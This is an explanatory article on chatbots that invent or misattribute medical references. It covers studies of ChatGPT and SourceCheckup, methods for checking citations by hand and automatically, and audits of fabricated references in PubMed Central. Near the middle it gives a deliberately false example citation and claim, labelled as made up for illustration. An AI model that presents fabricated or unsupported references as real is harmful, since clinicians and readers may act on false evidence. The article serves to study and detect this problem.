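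In March 2026, Kutluay and Kondil asked ChatGPT-5.3, with web search on, how to treat open fractures, in which the broken bone is exposed to the outside through a wound. They then asked for three PubMed-indexed references for each of the answer's 15 parts. Only 11 of the 45 references were completely correct. Another 19 were to real articles but had wrong details, such as the PMID or year. The other 15 failed verification, though some may be real books or guidelines that aren't in PubMed.

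The count of 11 correct references overstates ChatGPT's accuracy, because eight of them were the same review article, listed under eight different parts of the treatment. If each source is counted once, only 4 of 36 were completely correct.

The order of the requests may have contributed. ChatGPT wrote the medical answer first and supplied references afterwards, so the answer may not have come from the articles it cites. Even with search switched on, the model may not use it for every reference. Kutluay and Kondil present this single session as an example, not as an estimate of ChatGPT's usual performance.

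### Whether real sources support the claims

These counts don't show whether a real article supports the sentence that cites it. Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford built a system, SourceCheckup, to test this and published the study in *Nature Communications* in 2025. The figures below come from Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), in which they described an earlier preprint.

SourceCheckup generates medical questions from three kinds of text: the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, articles for doctors from the reference service UpToDate, and posts on AskDocs, a Reddit forum where the public asks medical questions. It puts each question to a model and collects the answer with its sources. It then splits the answer into individual statements and uses GPT-4 to check whether any of the sources supports each one. To test GPT-4's accuracy, physicians reviewed hundreds of statements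 and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the physicians' consensus more often than they agreed with each other.

The researchers tested five models on 1,200 questions, which produced more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models often gave web addresses that didn't work. The fifth, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web before answering, didn't have this problem. Yet up to 30% of its statements had no support in any source it cited, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The other models did worse, and as few as 10% of answers from Google's Gemini Pro had full support.

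In one answer, GPT-4 with search stated that the diagnostic criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to all individuals and groups. But the source it cited concluded that "the assumed equal impact of each criterion lacks support in the findings". The model's claim is an intrinsic hallucination if the search had put that conclusion in its input. In another answer, the model recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current through the heart in one direction. This error is extrinsic because the source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current both ways and use less energy.

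An unsupported statement can still be true, so the 30% is not a rate of false medical statements. SourceCheckup would count a correct fact that the model added from memory the same way as a dangerous mistake. The test is lenient in another respect, because a statement passes if any source in the answer supports it, even if the model cited a different one for it.

The type of question made a large difference. GPT-4 with search fully supported only 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit posts, and did better on questions from the Mayo Clinic and UpToDate. Wu and colleagues point out that the models therefore do worst for the people who may need the information most. Many of the Reddit questions lack clear answers or span several fields of medicine, which makes the answers harder to support with any source.

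These models date from early 2024, and newer ones may well do better, but most later studies of references don't show whether they do. Lotan and colleagues state that they didn't assess whether OpenEvidence's references support its clinical claims, and Liu, Jin and colleagues leave the question to future research. Kutluay and Kondil judged only whether each reference was relevant to the treatment step that ChatGPT had assigned it to, and found that all 30 of the references they could verify were. But an article can be about antibiotics for open fractures without supporting a particular statement about which antibiotic to give.

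### Why existence and support come apart

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a source, which are whether it exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is good enough for what the user plans to do. A list of references often covers only the first question, and not always reliably.

Software can ensure that every reference exists by copying it from a database, but the reference may not support the sentence it is attached to. For example, a tool that cited the main paper from ASPREE, a trial of aspirin, after every sentence would score 100% for existence, because its references would all be real and correct in every detail. It would score close to zero for support, except on questions about aspirin.

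Support is harder because it depends on the meaning of both the claim and the source. Search software mostly matches texts by subject, and a paper on the right subject can still contradict the claim. The paper on gambling criteria is an example, since it was about the question the model had answered wrongly.

Bernstein and colleagues describe the share of ChatGPT-5's references that were correct in every detail as an upper bound on how reliable the citations are, because some of the correct references may not support the recommendation. That holds if a reliable citation must be both correct and supportive. But the share of references that support the recommendation could be higher, because an article cited with a wrong page number or a shortened title can still back the claim.

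A reference can exist and support the claim but still be an inadequate basis for a medical decision. In the surgical test, three clinicians rated the quality of every reference from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 had the lowest average, 2.39, because more than half of its references were to health information websites, news and blogs. It cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers. Grok 3 had the highest hallucination rate, but its real references averaged 4.28. A chatbot can therefore do well on one of the three questions and badly on another.

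### What an abstract leaves out

A PubMed search returns abstracts, and the full article may be behind a paywall or on a site that blocks automated access. An abstract has little room for anything but the main results.

Suppose a trial's abstract reports that a drug lowered blood pressure in adults with diabetes, but the methods section adds that the trial excluded people over 70. A model given only the abstract might recommend the drug to a 75-year-old and cite the trial, and a reader who checks only the abstract won't notice the error. If the methods section had also been in the input, the model would at least have had the information it needed to avoid the mistake.

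A checker who sees only the abstract can also make the opposite mistake, counting a citation as unsupported when the evidence is in a table in the full article. A support rate measured against abstracts can therefore be too high or too low. Access to full text should help with both problems, but the test in which coding agents searched with a library login measured how many articles they found, not whether those articles supported any claims.

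A model may cite a study without having seen even its abstract. Liu, Jin and colleagues told the chatbots to use primary studies and avoid reviews, yet 66 of Claude's 240 answers mentioned a Cochrane review. In 17 answers, Claude wrote that it had used a review to find or verify studies. Taking a study's details from a good review is a sensible way to get the reference right, but the model then depends on the reviewers' description of the findings. The other two chatbots mentioned no Cochrane reviews but may have used some.

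The chatbots also cited 143 studies that the Cochrane reviewers had considered and rejected, most commonly because of an unsuitable study design (37 studies), treatment (34), comparison group (28) or patient group (25). Not all of these citations were mistakes, because the questions were broader than the reviews' criteria. But some trials had mixed suitable and unsuitable patients without reporting separate results for the suitable ones, a problem that may be impossible to detect from an abstract.

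## How invented references are caught, and what happens when they are not

Anyone with a browser can catch most fabricated references, because PubMed and Crossref are free to search. Checking whether a real paper supports a claim takes longer, because someone has to read it.

### Checking one reference by hand

The check has four steps:

1. Open the PMID in PubMed, or the DOI in a browser.
2. Compare the title and authors on the screen with those in the reference.
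3. If they differ, or if the identifier leads nowhere, search for the title.
4. Read the paper to see whether it supports the claim.

For example, a chatbot might write "AI-generated consultation notes leave out nothing of clinical importance" and add this reference. The article is real, but the claim and the errors are made up for illustration.

> Asgari, Montaña-Brown and others. A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs. NPJ Digital Medicine 2024;8:274. PMID 42179657.

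The number opens a record in PubMed, so the reference passes the first step. It fails the second because the record belongs to *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (2026), an article by the IMPACT Group in *Annals of Intensive Care*. Both titles contain "framework" and both papers are about AI in medicine, so someone in a hurry could miss the difference.

A title search shows that the cited article exists. It is by Asgari and colleagues, has PMID 40360677, and was published on 13 May 2025. The chatbot's reference therefore has a misattributed identifier. It is also corrupted, because the year is wrong and the title lacks its last four words.

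If the title the chatbot cited had ended in "for dental referral letters", PubMed might still have returned the same real paper as the nearest match. The reader would then have to search Crossref and Google Scholar too before calling the cited article fabricated.

The fourth step is to read the paper. It reports 1,712 omissions from the notes, 286 of them major, so it contradicts the chatbot's claim. Correcting the year, the title and the PMID would have left this error in place.

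| Step | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open the identifier | A PMID or DOI that does not exist | Whether the article exists |
| Compare title and authors | A misattributed identifier, or wrong details beside a correct one | Whether an article that doesn't match exists elsewhere |
| Search for the title | A fabricated reference, or a real article with corrupted details | Whether the article supports the claim |
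| Read the paper | An unsupported citation | Whether the study itself is sound |

The third step needs some judgement, because people shorten and misremember titles. In the *Lancet* audit of 2.5 million papers, as the blog beSpacific quotes it, Topaz and colleagues give the example of a reference to "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID". No article has that title, but a real one covers symptoms of depression and anxiety in people with intellectual disabilities who are entering adulthood, so the auditors treat the reference as a probable error rather than a fabrication.

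A retracted article can pass all four steps, because it exists and may well contain the claim the chatbot cites it for. Labenbacher (2026) found that freely available AI tools can't reliably detect or flag retracted papers, so the reader has to look for a retraction notice on the article's record.

Asking the chatbot to confirm its own references is a poor substitute for looking them up, as Gao and colleagues found with their second prompt. Naser suggests filtering references by whether several models agree on them. This is a better check than asking the chatbot to confirm them, because different models rarely invent the same article.

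### Automated checkers

Checking each reference in four steps is manageable for one answer but not for a journal that receives thousands of manuscripts. Shin, Lee and colleagues, who measured the error rates in AI-written cardiology reviews, also tested a checker based on chain-of-verification, a method in which a language model answers a series of checking questions before giving a verdict. They tested it on 270 references that experts had already judged. According to Yesil Science, the checker found 60 of the 62 problematic references (96.8%) and correctly passed 98.6% of the other 208, wrongly flagging about three. It caught every misattributed identifier and every fabrication, so the two references it missed must have had some other fault.

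Almost a quarter of the references in that set were faulty, and 60 of the checker's roughly 63 warnings were correct. Its warnings would be less reliable in a set where faulty references were rarer. If 100 of 10,000 references were faulty, it would catch about 97 of them but also flag about 140 sound ones, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. That may still be acceptable, because an editor can clear most false alarms by searching for the title.

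The test covered only cardiology, and a checker that relies on a language model can make mistakes in other fields. Yesil Science also gives no results for unsupported citations, although its article describes the new threat as real papers cited for claims that do not appear in them. In the study, a misattribution meant a valid PMID that opened a different article, and a checker can catch all of those without comparing a claim with a paper.

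Another approach is to replace the details a model has written with those in a database. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, tried this on BibTeX entries, the plain-text records from which many scientists generate their reference lists. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search switched on, the titles and author names for 931 real papers in medicine and three other fields and asked for the full entries. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which suggests that the models still relied heavily on memory.

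Rao and Callison-Burch then used a tool called clibib to fetch each paper's record, without using a language model, from Zotero, a reference manager, or from Crossref if that failed. When the models revised their entries against these records, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%. The revisions rarely made things worse (0.8%). When a model had to search and use the tool in a single stage, the gains were smaller and new errors were more common (4.8%).

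More than a fifth of the entries still had a mistake after the revision. The tool also works less well in medicine. When Rao and Callison-Burch used it to prepare the correct answers for the test, they got valid records for 49.4% of the medical papers, compared with more than 95% in materials science and quantum computing. They blame paywalls that Zotero can't get past. Paywalls can therefore make it harder to correct a reference, although PubMed offers the same details for free and the researchers used it to fill the gaps.

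The experiment doesn't show how well the tool would handle fabricated references, because every paper in it was real. A correct entry also doesn't mean that the paper supports the text, because if a model starts from the wrong paper's DOI, the tool will return an accurate record of the wrong paper.

### When doctors don't check

*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that gives some idea of how well doctors spot false evidence by reading it. Twenty doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery at four German hospitals each read four abstracts written by GPT-5 in its Thinking mode. Half the abstracts made accurate claims, and the rest made deliberately false ones with plausible explanations. The doctors rated each abstract and said whether they would act on it.

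| | Would act | Would not act | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate abstracts | 31 | 9 | 40 |
| False abstracts | 23 | 17 | 40 |

The doctors would have acted on 58% of the false abstracts and 78% of the accurate ones. The ratio of the two rates is 1.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.98 to 1.85, so the doctors may have been somewhat better than chance at telling them apart, or no better. They gave accurate and false abstracts similar scores for accuracy, precision, structure and grammar.

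The doctors gave abstracts they would act on higher scores for accuracy, precision and structure, but not for grammar. This correlation doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that persuasiveness alone drove their decisions, because a doctor who had already decided to trust an abstract might have scored it more generously.

The study tested false abstracts, not references. A doctor who looks up a fabricated reference finds no article, whereas the doctors in the study were given a complete abstract. Their answers were also hypothetical, and no patients were treated based on them. The sample was small as well, with 80 ratings from 20 doctors, and ratings by the same doctor are not independent. Still, the study suggests that careful reading can't replace looking up the source. Seifi and Seyfi make a similar point about invented references in neurocritical care, warning that a doctor who acts on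 a nonexistent trial isn't making an evidence-based decision, however confident the answer sounds.

### The Lancet audit

Authors, peer reviewers and editors also miss fabricated references. Some are later found through one person's persistence. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) mentions a librarian who found that 12 of the 14 references in an article on bowel surgery did not exist. Topaz and colleagues automated the search for their *Lancet* audit, published in May 2026, to find out how common such papers are.

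They took 2,471,758 papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, dated from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. These contained 125.6 million references, of which 97.1 million (77%) had a PMID. The team's software then did much the same as a reader following the first three steps above:

- It fetched the record for each PMID and compared it with the reference.
- It removed mismatches that came from faulty text extraction, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, screened out those that were only differences in formatting.
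- It searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title that none of them had counted as fabricated, and a real title with the wrong PMID counted as a reference error.

The software found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. That is about one in 24,000 of the references checked, but the rate rose steeply.

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Fabrication rate per 10,000 papers |
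|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | About 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 51.3 (last quarter) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 56.9 |

The last column appears to count references rather than papers, since one paper in 277 is only 36 per 10,000. If so, the number of fabricated references per affected paper also rose, from about 1.1 to 1.6.

Most of the affected papers (2,564, or 91%) had one or two fabricated references, and 246 had three or more. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes an extreme case, a 2025 paper on connecting the ureters to a piece of bowel. Of the 30 references checked in that paper, 18 were invented, all on this narrow subject and attributed to real urologists.

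Review articles contained fabricated references more often than other papers (16.7 against 10.6 per 10,000). But reviews tend to have longer reference lists, and so more chances to include a fabrication, so the comparison doesn't show that people who write reviews are more careless with each reference.

### What the audit can't show

The audit did not establish that AI wrote the references, a limitation listed in Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The data showed signs of paper mills. For instance, one pair of authors appeared on 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills can use chatbots, so both explanations could be true. Changes in which journals PubMed Central includes might also have raised the rate.

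The timing fits AI reasonably well. Topaz and colleagues argue that papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so AI-assisted papers would have appeared from mid-2024, when the sharpest rise began. But 200 days after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was only June 2023. The argument works only if there was another delay, such as the time authors took to start using chatbots for their references.

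The total is also uncertain. Three reviewers examined 500 entries without knowing the software's verdicts and put its precision at 91%. If that holds for all 4,046 references the software flagged, about 360 of them weren't fabricated. The validation didn't measure how many fabrications the software missed, and there are reasons to think it missed many. The software skipped the 23% of references without a PMID, and more than half of the fabricated references in Seifi and Seyfi's test had no identifier. It also covered only open-access papers.

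Ella Flemyng, who heads editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, called the findings serious but told Retraction Watch that a lot of detail about the method was missing. Mohammad Hosseini, who had written about hallucinated citations with David Resnik, called the analysis simplistic because it treats a reference central to a paper's argument the same as an incidental one. He considers inaccurate citations of real papers a bigger problem, and one that nobody can yet detect well.

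### An estimate with a baseline from before ChatGPT

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many more references have untraceable titles now than before chatbots. They did not determine which individual references a chatbot had invented. Their data covered 111 million references from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of recent papers in PubMed Central.

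They first looked for each title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. They then used GPT-4o-mini to help remove websites and other non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A final search in Google Scholar further reduced the number of unmatched references.

Some of the remaining references were real works that the databases lacked or that the software had misread. Such cases existed before ChatGPT, and their share was fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues took that share as the baseline and counted only the excess:

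estimated hallucinated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before chatbots

With invented figures, if 1.0% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 1.3% are now, the estimate is 0.3%. (The published figures come from a regression, which applies the same idea to monthly data.)

| Archive | Excess share, August 2025 | Estimated hallucinated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
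| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 hallucinated references for 2025, assuming that the trend continued to the end of the year. PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the August figure. The total may count some invented references twice, because a preprint and its journal version can both be in the data.

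Zhao's team estimates twice as many hallucinated references in PubMed Central for one month as the *Lancet* audit found in three years. Zhao's rate per reference examined is nearly 20 times the audit's rate for early 2026. Part of the gap must come from references without a PMID, which Zhao's team included. The team also didn't individually confirm that references were hallucinated, so anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would raise the estimate. For example, if authors began to cite more obscure sources, the resulting increase in unmatched titles would be counted as hallucination. The true number for PubMed Central could well lie between the two results.

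Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence than the *Lancet* audit that AI is causing the rise. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. This doesn't prove that AI is the cause, but it is hard to think of another change that would affect the same papers at the same time.

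Both studies found that fabricated references usually made up a small share of a paper's reference list. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched rose by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched rose by only 0.018 points. The most likely explanation is that authors accept a chatbot's suggestions, most of which are real, without checking every one.

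### From a manuscript into the literature

Editors and peer reviewers remove few of these references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Well-known journals offered only limited protection. The rate was lowest in the top tenth of journals by impact and highest in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between.

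Corrections are rare after publication. Topaz told ThePrint (2026) that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected. The team had flagged them only recently, so many publishers may not have known of the problem before the audit.

Experts disagree about whether a paper with an invented reference should be retracted. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of *JAMA* journals, argued in a commentary on the audit that it should, because its authors are responsible for all of it. Resnik and Topaz would base the decision on the reference's role in the paper. Topaz would retract a paper if its conclusions depended on invented sources, but thinks a correction is more proportionate when only one or two incidental references are invented.

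Topaz's team wants publishers to check references automatically before peer review. PLOS told Retraction Watch that it was exploring such screening. Taylor & Francis told the site that it sends papers with worrying references back to their authors, and usually rejects a paper if more than a small proportion of its references are worrying. According to The Decoder, the preprint server arXiv threatens to ban authors for one year if they submit unchecked AI output.

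### Reviews and guidelines

Doctors seldom read every trial on a treatment. They rely on reviews, and on guidelines that draw on those reviews. A fabricated reference could reach them the same way. For example, someone writing a review might ask a chatbot for evidence to support a claim about a drug and receive a reference to a trial that does not exist. Once the review is published, a guideline panel might copy both the claim and its reference, and a doctor might then prescribe the drug because the guideline recommends it.

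The first part of this route is well documented, since the *Lancet* audit found fabricated references in published reviews. There is much less evidence about guidelines. Topaz has told reporters that further analysis is turning up fabricated references in systematic reviews and clinical guidelines (MedPage Today, reposted by Awesome Capital, 2026), but this was an interview remark without published counts. GPT's draft of a lymphoma guideline shows that a chatbot can introduce invented studies into a guideline, but the researchers caught them in that case.

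Neither audit traces a treatment decision to a fabricated reference. A properly conducted systematic review also has some protection, because reviewers extract results from each study's full text, and an invented study has no full text. Background statements are probably more exposed, since authors often copy them with their references from earlier papers. Even then, a claim with an invented reference may be true, and a guideline panel may have other evidence for it.

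Government reports can contain such references too. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the 2025 children's health report from the Trump administration's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission, citing a news story in *Science* about its fake citations. They treat the case as hallucinated content, but a nonexistent study in a reference list doesn't by itself show whether a person or a language model invented it.

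### Databases and later models

A fabricated reference can also make later checks less reliable. Google Scholar creates entries for works it finds only in other papers' reference lists, so an article that nobody wrote can get an entry. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have become much more common since 2024. Someone who searches for the title may find the entry and stop checking. An entry without an abstract, a publisher's page or a PubMed record isn't enough to show that an article exists.

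Both audits could also mistake an invented reference for a real one if enough authors copied it. Zhao's team accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited a work with that title, and the *Lancet* audit counted a title as fabricated only if none of its four databases had it.

Zhao and colleagues also fear a loop in which models train on open-access papers, learn the fabricated references in them and repeat them to new authors. Developers do train models on such papers, so models could plausibly learn the references, but there is little sign so far that they repeat them. When Topaz's team gave 26 models passages with the fabricated references removed, the models produced different titles and almost never the same identifiers.

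That fits the findings on repetition, since a model is unlikely to memorise a fabricated reference that appears in a single paper. A fabrication that spreads through dozens of reference lists would be easier to learn, and a model that repeated it would give the same answer every time. The consistency checks that Agrawal and colleagues tested would then be less likely to catch it, because they depend on the model giving inconsistent answers.
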